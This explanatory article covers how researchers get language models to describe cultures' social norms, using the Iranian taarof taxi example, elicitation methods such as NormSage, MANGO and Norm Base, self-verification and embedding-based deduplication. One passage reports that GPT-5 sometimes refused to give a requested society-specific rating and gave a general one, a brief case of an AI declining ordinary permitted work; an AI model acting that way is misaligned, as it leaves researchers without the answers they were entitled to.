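# Whose cultural norms do language models report?

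## What is a social norm, and what does it mean for a model to report one?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, produce text in response to text. Researchers have begun to use them as sources of information about human societies. They ask a model which behaviour people in a certain country find acceptable, then compare its answer with what people from that country say.

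Suppose a taxi ride in Iran has just ended, and the driver says "Be my guest this time." Is it acceptable for the passenger to say thank you and leave without paying? The expected answer is no, because an Iranian passenger would hear the offer as a courtesy and insist on paying. *We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025) uses scenes like this one to test how well models handle *taarof*, the Iranian system of ritual politeness in which people offer, refuse and insist, often without meaning it literally.

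A model can get this right for reasons that have little to do with Iran. For example, it would give the same answer if it had only learned that passengers should generally pay their drivers.

### Norms, laws, habits and values

A social norm is a group's shared expectation about which behaviour is acceptable in a given situation. The expectation can differ by role. In the taxi example, the driver is expected to offer and the passenger to refuse.

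In *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri (2014) argues that people who follow a social norm hold two beliefs about their group. They believe that enough members behave as the norm requires, which is an empirical expectation. They also believe that enough members think one ought to behave that way and may punish those who don't, which is a normative expectation. Their preference for conforming depends on both beliefs. A passenger in Tehran insists on paying because other passengers do and because the driver would think badly of one who didn't. Without those beliefs, the passenger might well take the free ride.

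This dependence on other people separates social norms from moral ones. It is reasonable to excuse not paying one's dues by saying that nobody else pays, but a soldier can't excuse an atrocity by saying that the other soldiers did it. Conventions, such as putting the fork to the left of the plate, rest on the empirical expectation alone, so the only penalty for breaking one is usually a failure to coordinate with others.

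A social norm differs from a law, which is an explicit rule that a state backs with formal penalties. No legislature wrote the passenger's duty to insist, and nobody can say when it began. A norm also differs from a habit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) gives the example of brushing one's teeth in the morning, which most people do whether or not they expect others to do it. Common behaviour is therefore not enough to establish a norm, and a norm can exist where hardly anyone is seen obeying it. The same entry describes the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who hunted alone so that they would not have to share their prey. Hunting alone for that reason makes sense only if a norm of reciprocity was still in force.

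Values are broader than norms. A value is a belief about what is desirable, such as generosity or obedience, and one value may support many norms, even conflicting ones. One passenger who prizes generosity may think it gracious to accept a gift, while another may think one must never take advantage of a generous driver. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) found, in data from more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, that participants' answers to abstract value questionnaires only weakly recovered the priorities they set in concrete situations.

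Research on language models often blurs the distinction between values and norms. In *Is It Bad to Work All the Time?*, Liu, Samir and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 and people from four countries derive norms from film plots. They note that most earlier studies asked models questions from values surveys. They also cite a definition that separates values from norms, but say they largely ignore the distinction. A model could reproduce a country's survey answers about the importance of generosity and still be wrong about whether someone there is expected to pay for the taxi.

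### What people do and what they approve of

"What is the norm?" can mean two things. Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990), in *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, call what most people do the descriptive norm, and what most people approve or disapprove of the injunctive norm. The two are easy to confuse because they usually agree, so the psychologists studied littering, which nearly everyone disapproves of but many people do.

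In their first experiment, the researchers either cleaned the floor of a hospital parking garage or strewed it with rubbish, and left a handbill under the windscreen wiper of each visitor's car. As each of the 139 visitors walked back to the car, a member of the research team posing as a stranger either dropped a handbill or simply walked by. On the dirty floor 41 per cent of visitors littered, compared with 11 per cent on the clean one. When the stranger had just dropped a handbill, which drew attention to the floor, the gap widened to 54 per cent against 6 per cent. The experiment changed the evidence of what other people do there and how noticeable that evidence was, while society's disapproval of littering stayed the same.

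So asking how often Iranian passengers end up riding free and asking whether Iranians think it fine to accept a first offer could produce different answers, both true. Bicchieri also divides approval into what people personally think is right and what they believe others think is right. A group can follow a norm that most of its members privately dislike when each believes the rest support it, which psychologists call pluralistic ignorance. In an old survey cited in the Stanford entry, every landlord interviewed was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but on average they guessed that only half of other landlords would. If a model accurately described those landlords' own views, that description would be wrong as an account of what they expected of one another.

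The human datasets that researchers use to check models differ in which of these they measure. The largest comes from *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 25,422 people in 90 societies about 15 behaviours in each of 10 situations, such as laughing out loud in a library. Participants rated how appropriate each combination was, and some also rated how common it was. The team collected about 5,560 appropriateness ratings per combination worldwide but only about 377 ratings of commonness, or roughly four per society, so at the level of single societies the dataset is a record of personal approval. Liu and colleagues instead asked people to write down norms that they thought others in their culture would accept, which is closer to Bicchieri's normative expectation.

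The labels given to norms are not always reliable. *Sociocultural Norm Similarities and Differences via Situational Alignment and Explainable Textual Entailment* (CH-Wang, Saakyan and colleagues, 2023) presents its collection of Chinese and American norms as descriptive, meaning what people do, but one entry, "It's wrong to be a tattle-tale", is injunctive in Cialdini's terms.

### Why a country stands for a culture

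Yao and colleagues define culture as the social and institutional environment in which people grow up and act, and which shapes both their values and what they expect of each other. This definition doesn't mention countries, but most studies treat "Iranian culture" as the culture of people from Iran, largely for practical reasons. International surveys report their results by country, a country's name fits easily into a question, and researchers can check where a participant has lived.

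The stand-ins that studies use for a culture vary a good deal in quality. Liu and colleagues required participants to have lived in the relevant country for at least five of the past fifteen years. Their recruiting platform covers only English-speaking countries, so many participants lived abroad, and the team first showed them flags, festivals and historical sites to bring the home culture to mind. CH-Wang and colleagues used answers on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, to represent China, and an existing collection of rules written mostly by long-term US residents to represent America. More than 80 per cent of Zhihu's users are middle class, against 47 per cent of the American contributors, so some of the differences between the two sets may be due to class. Yao and colleagues screened people on seven markers together, including ethnicity, primary language, family background and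 the culture they said they belonged to.

The taxi example shows why nationality is a weak marker of a person's norms. Gohari Sadr and colleagues gave some of their scenes to 11 native Persian speakers, 11 heritage speakers, who typically learn the language at home in another country, and 11 non-Iranians. Where etiquette called for taarof, native speakers gave the expected response 81.8 per cent of the time, heritage speakers 60.0 per cent and non-Iranians 42.3 per cent. The groups are tiny, but the heritage speakers belong partly to Iranian culture, and even the native speakers did not all agree.

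### How a model arrives at an answer

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, most of it from the web. Liu and colleagues point out that this text is mainly in English and mainly by Western authors, and that the model receives it without attribution. No reliable label distinguishes an Iranian grandmother's advice from a tourist's blog post. If the text contains more English travel writing about Tehran taxis than writing by Iranians about them, the model may describe an Iranian passenger largely as a visitor would.

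A second stage turns this text predictor into an assistant. Developers train the model further on examples of instructions with good responses (instruction tuning) and on people's choices between competing responses (preference tuning). These steps make answers more helpful and less offensive. Liu and colleagues argue that they also bring in the norms of the developers, who are typically Western. A bland, courteous answer about Iran may therefore come more from this stage than from the training text about Iran.

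Chance also affects which answer a model gives. A model computes a probability for every possible next word, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose the taxi question gives "no" a probability of 0.7 and "yes" 0.3. Ten people who ask it will probably get a mixture, and a researcher who asks once may report the less likely answer as the model's view. Researchers usually address this by asking repeatedly and averaging the answers. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) asked four models to estimate the ratings from the 90-society survey. They asked every question five times, which took 67,340 calls for GPT-5 alone. Five times was not always enough. On a scale where 1 would mean that chance had no effect on how the societies compared, the averaged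 answers scored 0.94 for Claude Opus 4.6 but only 0.59 for GPT-5.4.

Researchers also use models to compare texts. An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that a model computes for a piece of text. Texts with related meanings tend to get vectors that point in similar directions. Researchers usually measure how close two vectors *u* and *v* are by the cosine of the angle between them, (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|), which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

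CH-Wang and colleagues used this score to match American situations with Chinese ones. They kept 3,069 pairs that scored above 0.895, and when they checked 100 by hand, about 80 per cent were true matches. But a match in topic is little evidence that the norms agree. When a student tells a teacher that a classmate cheated, for example, the American rule is that tattling is wrong, while the Chinese rule is that there is nothing wrong with reporting the cheating. "It is polite to accept the driver's offer" and "It is polite to refuse the driver's offer" would probably also lie close together, since they differ by a single word.

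### Four things an answer might show

Bicchieri imagines the last person left on earth, for whom broken chairs would still exist but social norms would not, because norms existed only in what people expected of one another. Likewise, a model's statement about Iranian taxi etiquette is true or false because of what Iranians expect, and nothing inside the model can settle which.

A correct statement is only one kind of evidence about the model. The taxi question has at least four versions, each testing something different.

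| Evidence of | A version of the taxi question | What to compare the answer with |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of a culture | How would people in Iran judge a passenger who accepts the offer? | Judgements by Iranians |
| Imitation of its members | You are an Iranian passenger and the driver makes the offer. What do you say? | Iranians' own replies to the same scene |
| The model's default view | A taxi driver makes the offer. Is it fine to accept? | No correct answer exists; one can ask whose norms it resembles |
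| Conduct | An assistant handling a traveller's messages in Tehran receives the offer and has to reply | What the assistant does |

Knowledge here means only the ability to state or estimate a group's norms accurately when asked. Imitation means saying what a member of the group would say. The default view is the answer the model gives when the question names no culture. Conduct is what the model does when a norm is relevant to a task but nobody has asked about the norm.

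A model that knows a norm may not follow it. It could explain taarof correctly when asked and then, as a traveller's assistant, accept the taxi driver's offer with "That's very kind, thank you so much!" A model could also follow a norm in some situations without understanding it. If it had learned only that Iranians refuse things, it would do well in the taxi scene but badly in another of Gohari Sadr and colleagues' scenes, where an employee brings a traditional tea to a meeting and the chief executive would give offence by declining it. Taarof is out of place in about 30 per cent of their scenes, so that a model that always refuses is not mistaken for one that understands the norm.

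Their results also show that it can be hard to tell which of the four a test has measured. The models had to reply in role and were not asked to state a rule, so the test covers imitation and a staged form of conduct. On scenes that called for taarof, one model, DeepSeek V3, gave the expected reply 36.6 per cent of the time in English and 68.6 per cent when the researchers translated the scenes into Persian. Since the model was the same, missing information cannot explain all its failures in English. But the Persian score does not prove that the model could state the rule, because it may only have continued a Persian conversation the way such conversations tend to go. When the researchers left the words "in Iran" out of the English version, the larger models' scores hardly changed, which suggests that naming the country had done little to shift those models from their default.

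A model can give its default view even when the question tests its knowledge of a particular society. In 195 of its 82,935 calls, GPT-5 refused to give Eriksson and colleagues just the number they asked for. Some of those refusals still included a rating, but it was for people in general rather than the society in question, so the researchers excluded it.

Liu and colleagues argue that surveys suit people better than models, because people's behaviour is largely consistent with the values they report, whereas a model has no stable persona. They are probably right about models but overstate how consistent people are. The Stanford entry reviews decades of studies in which personal beliefs about right and wrong predicted behaviour poorly, beginning with a 1934 report that anti-Chinese attitudes were widespread in the United States, yet actual Chinese people were treated tolerantly. Beliefs about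 what others expect predicted behaviour better.

Following a norm also doesn't show that someone endorses it. An Iranian passenger may find it tiresome to insist on paying, but do it because the driver expects it. When a model writes "No, I couldn't possibly. Please, let me pay", its reply fits the norm just as well as the passenger's behavior does, but it is no better evidence that the model shares the values behind the norm.

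## How do researchers get a model to describe a culture's norms?

A researcher can ask a model to write the rules for taking a taxi in Iran, or describe the driver's offer and ask how acceptable it is to ride for free. Any such procedure is called elicitation.

In an open format, the model writes the norms. It might list rules about tipping and where to sit without mentioning the driver's offer. In a closed format, the researcher supplies the situation and the possible answers, so the model has to address the offer but cannot answer that some other part of the ride matters more to Iranians.

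Researchers developed most of the open procedures between 2022 and 2024, on GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which OpenAI has since replaced several times. The scores from those years apply only to those models, but later studies have reused the procedures' prompts, filters and rating scales.

### Asking for a list

The simplest open prompt asks the model for sentences about a culture. In *Extracting Cultural Commonsense Knowledge at Scale*, Nguyen, Razniewski and colleagues (2023) told GPT-3 to "write 20 short sentences about notable" food, clothing or another aspect of life in a given country or religion. They covered 196 countries and 14 religions, ran every prompt ten times and got 188,061 different sentences.

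One of GPT-3's sentences about Chinese clothing was "In the winter, people in China wear coats and scarves to keep warm." This is true, but it isn't a norm, and it would be just as true of Canada. The team had also mined web pages for sentences on the same topic and found that Chinese people wear white to funerals because they associate the colour with mourning. Crowdworkers rated the two collections as about equally plausible, at 1.26 out of 2 for GPT-3 and 1.25 for the web. When the prompt left the content open, GPT-3 often produced statements nobody would dispute. Later procedures gave the model a more specific starting point.

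### Starting from a conversation

People rarely state norms when they talk, but they follow them, break them and complain when others break them. In *NORMSAGE*, Fung, Charkaborty and colleagues (2022) therefore asked GPT-3 to extract norms from dialogue. Most of their English transcripts came from television, including *Friends*, *Fresh off the Boat* (about a Taiwanese family in America) and *Citizen Khan* (about a Pakistani family in Britain). The Chinese material was mainly text messages, phone calls and online videos.

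The researchers cut each transcript into five-line pieces. For each piece, they gave GPT-3 a short description of the data, the lines and a question about the norms in them. In one piece, a boy says he hates his new home and wants to go back to Washington. His mother answers that they have to make the best of it, as she is doing with an irritating neighbour. GPT-3 produced the norm that it is "considered polite to try to make the best of a situation", even if one doesn't like it.

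That norm isn't specific to any culture. A fuller version of the prompt could also include each speaker's culture, which GPT-3 had identified from a Wikipedia summary. For *Outsourced*, a comedy about an American salesman who has to train his replacement in India, GPT-3 returned "Todd Anderson: American" and "Puro: Indian". The fuller prompt produced statements about particular countries. According to one, good manners in India require a host to offer guests food and drink whether or not they accept. According to a contrasting statement, Americans simply let the guest decline.

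The rule about India comes from an English-language comedy about an American abroad, though it sounds plausible. When researchers choose the scripts, they also choose which situations can come up and whose view of them the model reads. The same is true of Liu and colleagues' later study of film plots, which uses plot summaries instead of dialogue. Fung and colleagues collected about 20,500 distinct norms and counted 1,250 as specific to a culture.

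### Asking for a contrast

In *Cultural Commonsense Knowledge for Intercultural Dialogues*, Nguyen, Razniewski and Weikum (2024) returned to asking the model directly, without source texts. Their method, MANGO, prompts GPT-3.5 to compare cultures.

The prompt starts with a statement that the model "writes culture-specific commonsense assertions". Next come five examples written by people, each comparing two views of the same thing. In one, rice is a staple food in East Asia and a side dish in European countries. The prompt ends with a request such as "Please write assertions where one of the cultures is: Japan." GPT-3.5 responded with an assertion about tipping, which it described as "Not a common practice" in Japan and as common and expected in the American service industry.

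A separate set of prompts names a concept without specifying any cultures. Given "chopsticks", GPT-3.5 described them as standard utensils in Japan that people in Western countries consider exotic.

The researchers named only a concept or a culture in each prompt and let the model supply a fitting match. Asking about specific pairs, such as tipping in Japan, would have been impractical because the full run used 31,196 concepts and 10,796 cultures. These would make about 337 million pairs, many of them pointless, such as reindeer herding in Singapore. The researchers also fed new concepts and cultures from the answers back in as prompts, which expanded the list from 286 cultures to more than ten thousand. The model fees came to about $112, and the whole run could finish in under five hours. After the software merged near-identical answers, 167,396 statements remained.

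Asking for contrasts steers the model away from obvious norms, such as wearing a coat in winter. But contrasts also leave out norms that societies share, such as those common to Japan and the United States, so a collection built this way probably makes societies look more different than they are. The model also chooses which societies to use for comparison. The United States has 9,097 statements in the collection, about twice as many as Japan, which has the second most.

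Many of the statements aren't norms in the strict sense. Nguyen and colleagues define an assertion as a cultural belief, norm or common practice, so the collection mixes what people do (descriptive norms) with what they approve of (injunctive norms). For example, the statement that few people tip in Japan is descriptive. Some of GPT-3.5's answers also included the injunctive point that tipping there can seem rude, and the merged statement combines the two.

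### Filling in a frame

MANGO leaves the choice of topics largely to the model. In *Multi-Cultural Norm Base*, Pham, Qu and colleagues (2024) wanted to choose the situations themselves without having to find conversations from every culture, so they described each situation by ten social factors. Five concern the conversation: its culture, topic, location and formality, and whether it involves a greeting, a request, an apology, persuasion or criticism. The other five concern the two speakers: their ages, their genders, how they are related, how close they are and which has more power.

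A frame is one complete set of values for the ten factors. It might specify Chinese culture, an apology, office affairs, a restaurant and a formal tone, with a young woman speaking to an older man who is her boss. The researchers list these values in a prompt, ask GPT-3.5 for the norms that apply and supply sentence patterns such as "In [X] culture, it is good to do action [Y], under situation [Z]". A hypothetical answer is "In Chinese culture, it is good to apologise to your boss in person, when your mistake has delayed a project."

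The values that the team lists allow more than 60 million combinations, and many of them make no sense. Their own example is a student and a professor discussing trivialities in a police station. To weed these out, they took the following steps:

1. They asked GPT-3.5 whether each of 100,000 random frames was realistic, and kept only the verdicts to which it gave a probability above 0.85.
2. They added 6,433 frames that people had already labelled, and trained a smaller model on the combined set.
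3. They kept the frames that the smaller model accepted with a probability of 0.995, and removed any that broke one of 30 handwritten rules.

This left 28,804 frames for six cultures: American, British, Canadian, Chinese, Indian and Afghan. GPT-3.5 generated norms from these frames, and 155,929 remained after duplicate removal and a correctness check.

Pham and colleagues specified nearly everything about the situation, but they report that GPT-3.5 could not use all the factors and that many norms came out too general as a result. If the model ignores the boss's age and the restaurant, the 28,804 frames contain much less variety than one would expect from their number.

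The sentence pattern also restricts the answers, because a sentence that begins "It is good to" can't be used to report that people disagree or that no norm covers the case. Every norm in the collection is a recommendation, so when the team needed examples of unacceptable behaviour to train a classifier, they had to make them by negating the recommendations.

*NormGenesis* (2025) specified even more in advance. It prompted for ten norms in each of 12 categories in Korean, Chinese and English, 360 in all, and worded the prompts so that the English and Chinese norms would correspond to the Korean ones. The three sets are easy to compare, but any similarity between them is partly due to that wording.

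### Building a chain

A custom that unfolds over several turns, such as taarof, is hard to describe well in a single sentence. In *LLMs as Cultural Archives*, Tonga, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write sequences of actions instead. Their Cultural Commonsense Knowledge Graph links actions with if-then statements. A link can state what a person needs to do before an action, what they will want to do after it, or how it affects them. It can also state what other people will want to do next, or how the action affects those people. For example, "If someone gives a gift, they get thanked" states an effect on the giver.

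The researchers first prompt GPT-4o to "Generate as many if-then cultural commonsense knowledge statements as possible" for one of five countries (China, Indonesia, Japan, England or Egypt) and one of 65 subtopics, such as breakfast or wedding dowries. They then give the model a statement of the form "if A, then B" and ask for both the steps that lead from A to B and what happens after B. They repeat this expansion three times, carrying forward at most six new statements for each action.

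Iran was not one of the countries, but an invented chain for the taxi ride shows what the format can express:

- If the driver refuses the fare, then the passenger offers it again.
- If the passenger offers it again, then the driver refuses again.
- If the driver refuses again, then the passenger insists.
- If the passenger insists, then the driver takes the money.

A rule of thumb such as "It is polite to insist on paying" would leave out the driver's part and the number of rounds.

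The run produced 37,363 statements in English and 16,709 in the countries' own languages. Two native speakers per country then checked a sample, and accepted between 81.0 per cent (Indonesia) and 96.6 per cent (England) of the English statements as correct. To be correct, a statement only had to describe two actions that made sense and a link between them that held. "If someone buys groceries, they will want to cook" would pass, even though it doesn't describe what anyone approves of.

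The verdicts on whole chains varied far more. The judges found 96.1 per cent of the English chains about Egypt coherent, but only 42.9 per cent of those about Japan, although the chains averaged about 17 steps for Egypt and 18 for Japan. With 50 chains and two judges for each set, it is hard to tell whether GPT-4o did worse on Japan or its judges were stricter.

### Giving the model a situation to judge

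In 1974 the psychologists Price and Bouffard used a closed format to study norms, asking people to rate how appropriate various behaviours were in various situations. Recent studies put the same kind of question to models. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025) has models rate 37 behaviours in 15 situations, or 555 combinations, from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). A sample of 555 Americans had already rated the same combinations, with about 40 ratings for each. The model returns one number for each combination, which researchers can compare directly with the human average.

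Eriksson and colleagues asked for ratings in the same way in their 90-society comparison, on a scale from −2.5 to +2.5. Each society's average for a combination is based on the ratings of a median of 54 people. Answers in an open format are harder to compare. If a model lists twelve norms for Japan and a Japanese participant lists nine, someone first has to decide which of them are about the same thing.

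Researchers can learn only about the behaviors on their list. The list includes laughing in a library but not refusing a taxi driver's gift, so a model could do well on all 150 combinations and still be unable to describe taarof. Some questions also can't be asked in every society. The survey left out its items on kissing and flirting in some places, which may well be where the answers would have stood out most.

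Researchers can also use open and closed formats in sequence. For *Can I introduce my boyfriend to my grandmother?*, Saffari, Shafiei and colleagues (2024) first had Claude 3.5 Sonnet draft 2,100 Iranian norms. They gave it a list of settings, such as mosques, and asked for norms that might surprise outsiders. Three native Farsi speakers edited the drafts and removed the irrelevant, repetitive and nonsensical ones, leaving 1,500. They later added others, bringing the total to 1,699.

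In the closed part that follows, the prompt gives a model a setting, a behaviour and sometimes a description of the person, and the model must choose one of three labels: Expected, Normal or Taboo. The native speakers had labelled it taboo for a woman to travel abroad without her spouse's permission, but GPT-4o answered "Expected".

The choice of labels can cause errors. Saffari and colleagues defined "Normal" as tolerated but not necessarily common or preferred, which is not how most people use the word. The native speakers' agreement was 76 per cent for Taboo but only 38 per cent for Normal, on a scale where 100 per cent is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. GPT-4o also had trouble with Normal, scoring 0.19 out of 1 on the normal norms and 0.81 on the taboo ones when the English prompt mentioned Iran. Some of its apparent ignorance of Iran may be confusion about the label, which Iranians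 also found confusing.

Labels can fit norms less well when there are only two to choose from. A prompt in *ScopeBench* (2026) shows the model a norm and asks whether it is UNIVERSAL, meaning it applies in most human societies, or SPECIFIC, meaning it belongs mainly to one culture, country or region. A norm that holds in about half the world's societies fits neither definition, but the model has to pick one.

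The formats divide the decisions between researcher and model as follows.

| Format | What the researcher decides | What the model decides |
|---|---|---|
| List | The country or religion and a broad topic | Which facts to mention |
| Dialogue (NormSage) | The transcripts | Which norms the lines reflect and, in the fuller version, each speaker's culture |
| Contrast (MANGO) | One culture or one concept, and the example pairs | The missing half, the culture to compare with and the difference between them |
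| Frame (Norm Base) | Ten factors and the sentence pattern | Which behaviour to recommend and, in part, which frames are realistic |
| Chain (Knowledge Graph) | The country, the subtopic and the types of link | The actions and their order |
| Rating or label | The society, the situation, the behaviour and the scale | One point on the scale |

### Asking the model to check its own work

A model that writes 155,929 norms will get some of them wrong, and few research teams can pay people to read them all. Fung and colleagues therefore used self-verification, in which the model that wrote a norm also judges it. They gave GPT-3 each norm with the question "Is this a correct/acceptable social norm?" and told it to answer yes or no and then explain.

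The program ignores the bare answer and looks at how strongly the model leaned towards it. If *P*(yes) and *P*(no) are the probabilities that GPT-3 gives to the two words, its confidence in the norm is

*c* = *P*(yes) / (*P*(yes) + *P*(no)).

NormSage drops every norm for which *c* is below 0.7. Suppose "yes" has a probability of 0.6, "no" has 0.2 and other words share the rest. Then *c* is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75, so NormSage keeps the norm.

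The program separately checks whether the norm is relevant to the conversation. It prompts GPT-3 to classify the dialogue as entailing the norm, contradicting it or being irrelevant to it, and drops the norm if the first two options together get less than 0.6 of the probability. Contradiction counts as relevant because breaking a norm is also evidence about it. In a scene from *Citizen Khan*, Mr Khan talks over a man who has just told him the place is booked. GPT-3 classified this as contradicting the norm of giving others a chance to speak, so the norm passed this check.

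Pham and colleagues reused the yes-or-no question, added the frame and raised the cut-off to 0.85. The new cut-off is stricter than it looks because, as they describe it, it applies to the probability of "Yes" itself. The norm in the example above, at 0.6, would fail.

The procedure can be circular. If GPT-3 wrote something false about India because its training text often repeated the same mistake, that text will also lead it to answer "yes". The check can catch a chance mistake, since GPT-3 may not make it again. It is much less likely to catch a mistake that the model makes consistently, and mistakes about unfamiliar cultures are likely to be consistent.

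Self-verification improves the output. Fung and colleagues showed crowdworkers the norms that different methods had drawn from 100 conversations. The workers rated 25.5 per cent of GPT-3's unchecked norms among the best for their conversation, compared with 51.3 per cent of those that had passed the checks. However, the workers judged each norm against a conversation, so much of the improvement may have come from the question about relevance.

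The team also tested the question about correctness by itself, on 100 norms that GPT-3 had written. Human annotators had agreed that half were correct and half incorrect. GPT-3 classified 81 per cent of them as the annotators had, while T0pp, a model one-sixteenth of its size, got 82 per cent. The gap was wider when the norms were ranked by score. T0pp ranked a correct norm above an incorrect one 92.0 per cent of the time, compared with 85.3 per cent for GPT-3.

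T0pp checked norms better than GPT-3 did, even though crowdworkers rated the norms it wrote itself only 2.0 out of 5 for correctness. Fung and colleagues suspect that GPT-3 did worse because it had written the sentences being checked, and so tended to treat its own content and phrasing as signs of correctness. This is a measurable form of the circularity objection. The effect was modest, but annotators had agreed on every norm in the test, so the test contained few of the borderline cases where a bias towards the model's own phrasing would do most harm.

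Norm Base provides a harder test, because people from each culture rated 200 norms that had already passed the 0.85 cut-off for GPT-3.5's confidence. On a scale from 1 to 5, average correctness for all cultures but the British ranged from 3.84 for Indian norms to 4.05 for Canadian ones. British norms averaged only 3.16, barely above the middle of the scale.

The British score is odd, since GPT-3.5's training data surely included more about Britain than about Afghanistan, whose norms scored 4.02. One explanation is that the British raters were harsher. They also gave the lowest score, 3.29, for how well-formed the sentences were, even though the sentences for all six cultures followed the same patterns. But they weren't harsher on every measure, since they rated the relevance of the norms at 3.86, about the same as the other raters did.

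Pham and colleagues give two different numbers of raters. They list having a single annotator per culture as a limitation, but say elsewhere that five native workers scored each norm. The British score of 3.16 may therefore be one person's opinion. It is harder to dismiss if it came from five raters, because the British raters agreed with one another about correctness more than those of any other culture did.

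Whatever explains Britain's lower ratings, the filter didn't catch the problem. More norms survived for Britain than for any other culture, 34,213 from 5,133 frames, or nearly seven per frame. Afghanistan kept fewer than four per frame. Removing duplicates also affected these figures, so they don't measure the filter alone. Still, a check that tracked what British people think should have left Britain with fewer norms, or at least better ones. The other cultures' average ratings of around 4 show that the people described found most of what GPT-3.5 wrote acceptable, but nobody rated the norms that the filter rejected, so the averages don't show that self-verification was the reason.

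Other teams have used people, rather than the model itself, to check the norms. Human checking is reliable but slow, and it limits a collection to a few thousand norms. Saffari and colleagues had native speakers edit 2,100 Iranian norms drafted by Claude, and the editors cut 600 of them (29 per cent), some only because they were repetitive. The team had also asked Claude to label each norm as expected, normal or taboo, but only to make it more decisive, and they discarded the labels.

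A newer approach uses one model to write the norms and another to grade them. In *NORMCRAFT*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, to read a scenario and state the norms that apply. A second model uses those norms in its reply. For instance, when someone asks for sunscreen advice, it may use the norms to add what clothing is appropriate locally. GPT-5.6 Luna gives each norm up to 4 points, based on how it compares with a reference norm from an existing collection.

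Using models from different developers to write and judge the norms avoids the problem of GPT-3 grading its own sentences. But the judge now checks whether a norm matches the reference, so if the reference is wrong about a country, a norm that repeats the error gets full marks.

Zhang and colleagues also had two people check the judge on 200 replies to 50 scenarios. They scored the replies, not the norms themselves. For most methods, the share of replies in which they found at least one claim that matched the reference was within five percentage points of the judge's. For one method, the judge found a match in 64 per cent of replies, while the people found one in 55 per cent. In the full test of 483 queries, the trained norm writer scored 76.8 per cent, and an untrained version that saw only three examples scored 74.1. In the sample that people checked, the untrained version was slightly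 ahead, at 75 per cent to 73.

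## How much do the descriptions repeat one another?

Checking the correctness of each norm separately doesn't detect repetition, so a collection can pass with forty versions of the same rule about tipping. Norm Base contains 155,929 norms for six cultures. The number of distinct norms depends on what counts as a repeat, and research teams have counted repeats in very different ways.

It helps to ask which answers are repeating which:

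| Answers compared | Example | Why they might agree |
|---|---|---|
| Samples of one prompt | A model lists norms for taxi passengers in Iran, then lists them again | The model gives a few norms a high probability |
| Paraphrases of a prompt | "List taxi etiquette in Iran" and "How should taxi passengers behave in Iran?" | The wording of the question has little effect |
| Cultures | A model lists norms for Iran and then for Japan | The societies share the norms, or the model describes both in the same way |
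| Models | Two models list norms for Iran | Both learned the same facts, or the same mistakes |

Descriptions should sometimes agree. If diners in Japan don't tip, every model should report that in every sample and under every wording. Descriptions can also repeat one another too little. In Eriksson and colleagues' 90-society comparison, GPT-5.4's ratings varied a good deal by chance even after the team asked every question five times.

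### Deduplication with a cut-off

Deduplication means removing or merging statements with the same meaning. The usual method is to compute an embedding for each statement and drop one of any pair whose cosine similarity is above a cut-off. Pham and colleagues did this for Norm Base with BERT, an early embedding model, and a cut-off of 0.95. They compared norms only within each culture.

Fung and colleagues used the same model and cut-off for NormSage, but compared each new norm with every norm already in the library. This matters when two societies share a rule. For example, "In India, it is polite to offer guests tea" and "In Pakistan, it is polite to offer guests tea" differ by one word. If their similarity score is above 0.95, NormSage keeps whichever came first and discards the other country's norm, while Norm Base would keep both.

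A similarity cut-off of 0.95 can miss paraphrases and still merge opposites. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, illustrates this with the sentences "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" and "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity". People had rated their similarity at 0.96 out of 1. Nine embedding models gave the pair scores from 0.82 to 0.95, but gave the first sentence and its negation scores from 0.93 to 0.97. Going by these rounded scores, a filter that merges everything above 0.95 would merge the opposites with three of the models and the paraphrases with none.

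Cao chose that single example to make a point. The wider test took thousands of sentence pairs that people had already rated for similarity and used software to negate the first sentence of each pair. Among the pairs rated closest in meaning, the embeddings placed the first sentence nearer to its paraphrase in 77 per cent of cases and nearer to its negation in the rest. For pairs one step less similar, the negation was nearer about half the time.

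Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, traces the problem to how people write. To reverse a rule, one usually changes a word or two. To restate it, one changes most of the words. The taxi example shows how large the difference can be:

- "It is polite to accept the driver's offer."
- "It is polite to refuse the driver's offer."
- "Passengers should say yes when a cabbie waives the fare."

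One measure of shared wording is the number of words two sentences have in common divided by the number of different words in the pair. The first two sentences share seven of nine words (0.78) but give opposite advice. The first and third share only "the", one of 17 words (0.06), but give the same advice. In Frias's test sentences, this measure averaged about 0.72 for natural reversals and 0.06 for full restatements.

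Frias also tested a deduplication filter from LangChain, a toolkit for building applications on language models, which has a default cut-off of 0.95. In 20 to 90 per cent of cases, depending on which of nine embedding set-ups it used, the filter removed text that disagreed with the original. The audit used only ten sentence pairs of each type per task. The embeddings did reflect reversals to some extent. When reversals and paraphrases shared equally many words with the original, the two best set-ups scored the paraphrase higher 79 to 90 per cent of the time. But the best cut-off depended on how much wording a pair shared, and a filter with one fixed cut-off can't adjust for that.

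Some of this depends on the embedding model's training data. *Revealing the Blind Spot of Sentence Encoder Evaluation by HEROS* (Chiang, Chuang and colleagues, 2023) tested 60 embedding models on sentences with one small change. Models trained on paraphrases mostly treated a negation as a large change. Most of the models trained on a broad mix of more than a billion sentence pairs rated a negated sentence as closer to the original than a sentence with one synonym swapped in. That mix includes many questions paired with their answers, and "it is polite" and "it is not polite" are equally good matches for the question "Is it polite?" MANGO and the Knowledge Graph both used an embedding model from this broadly trained family.

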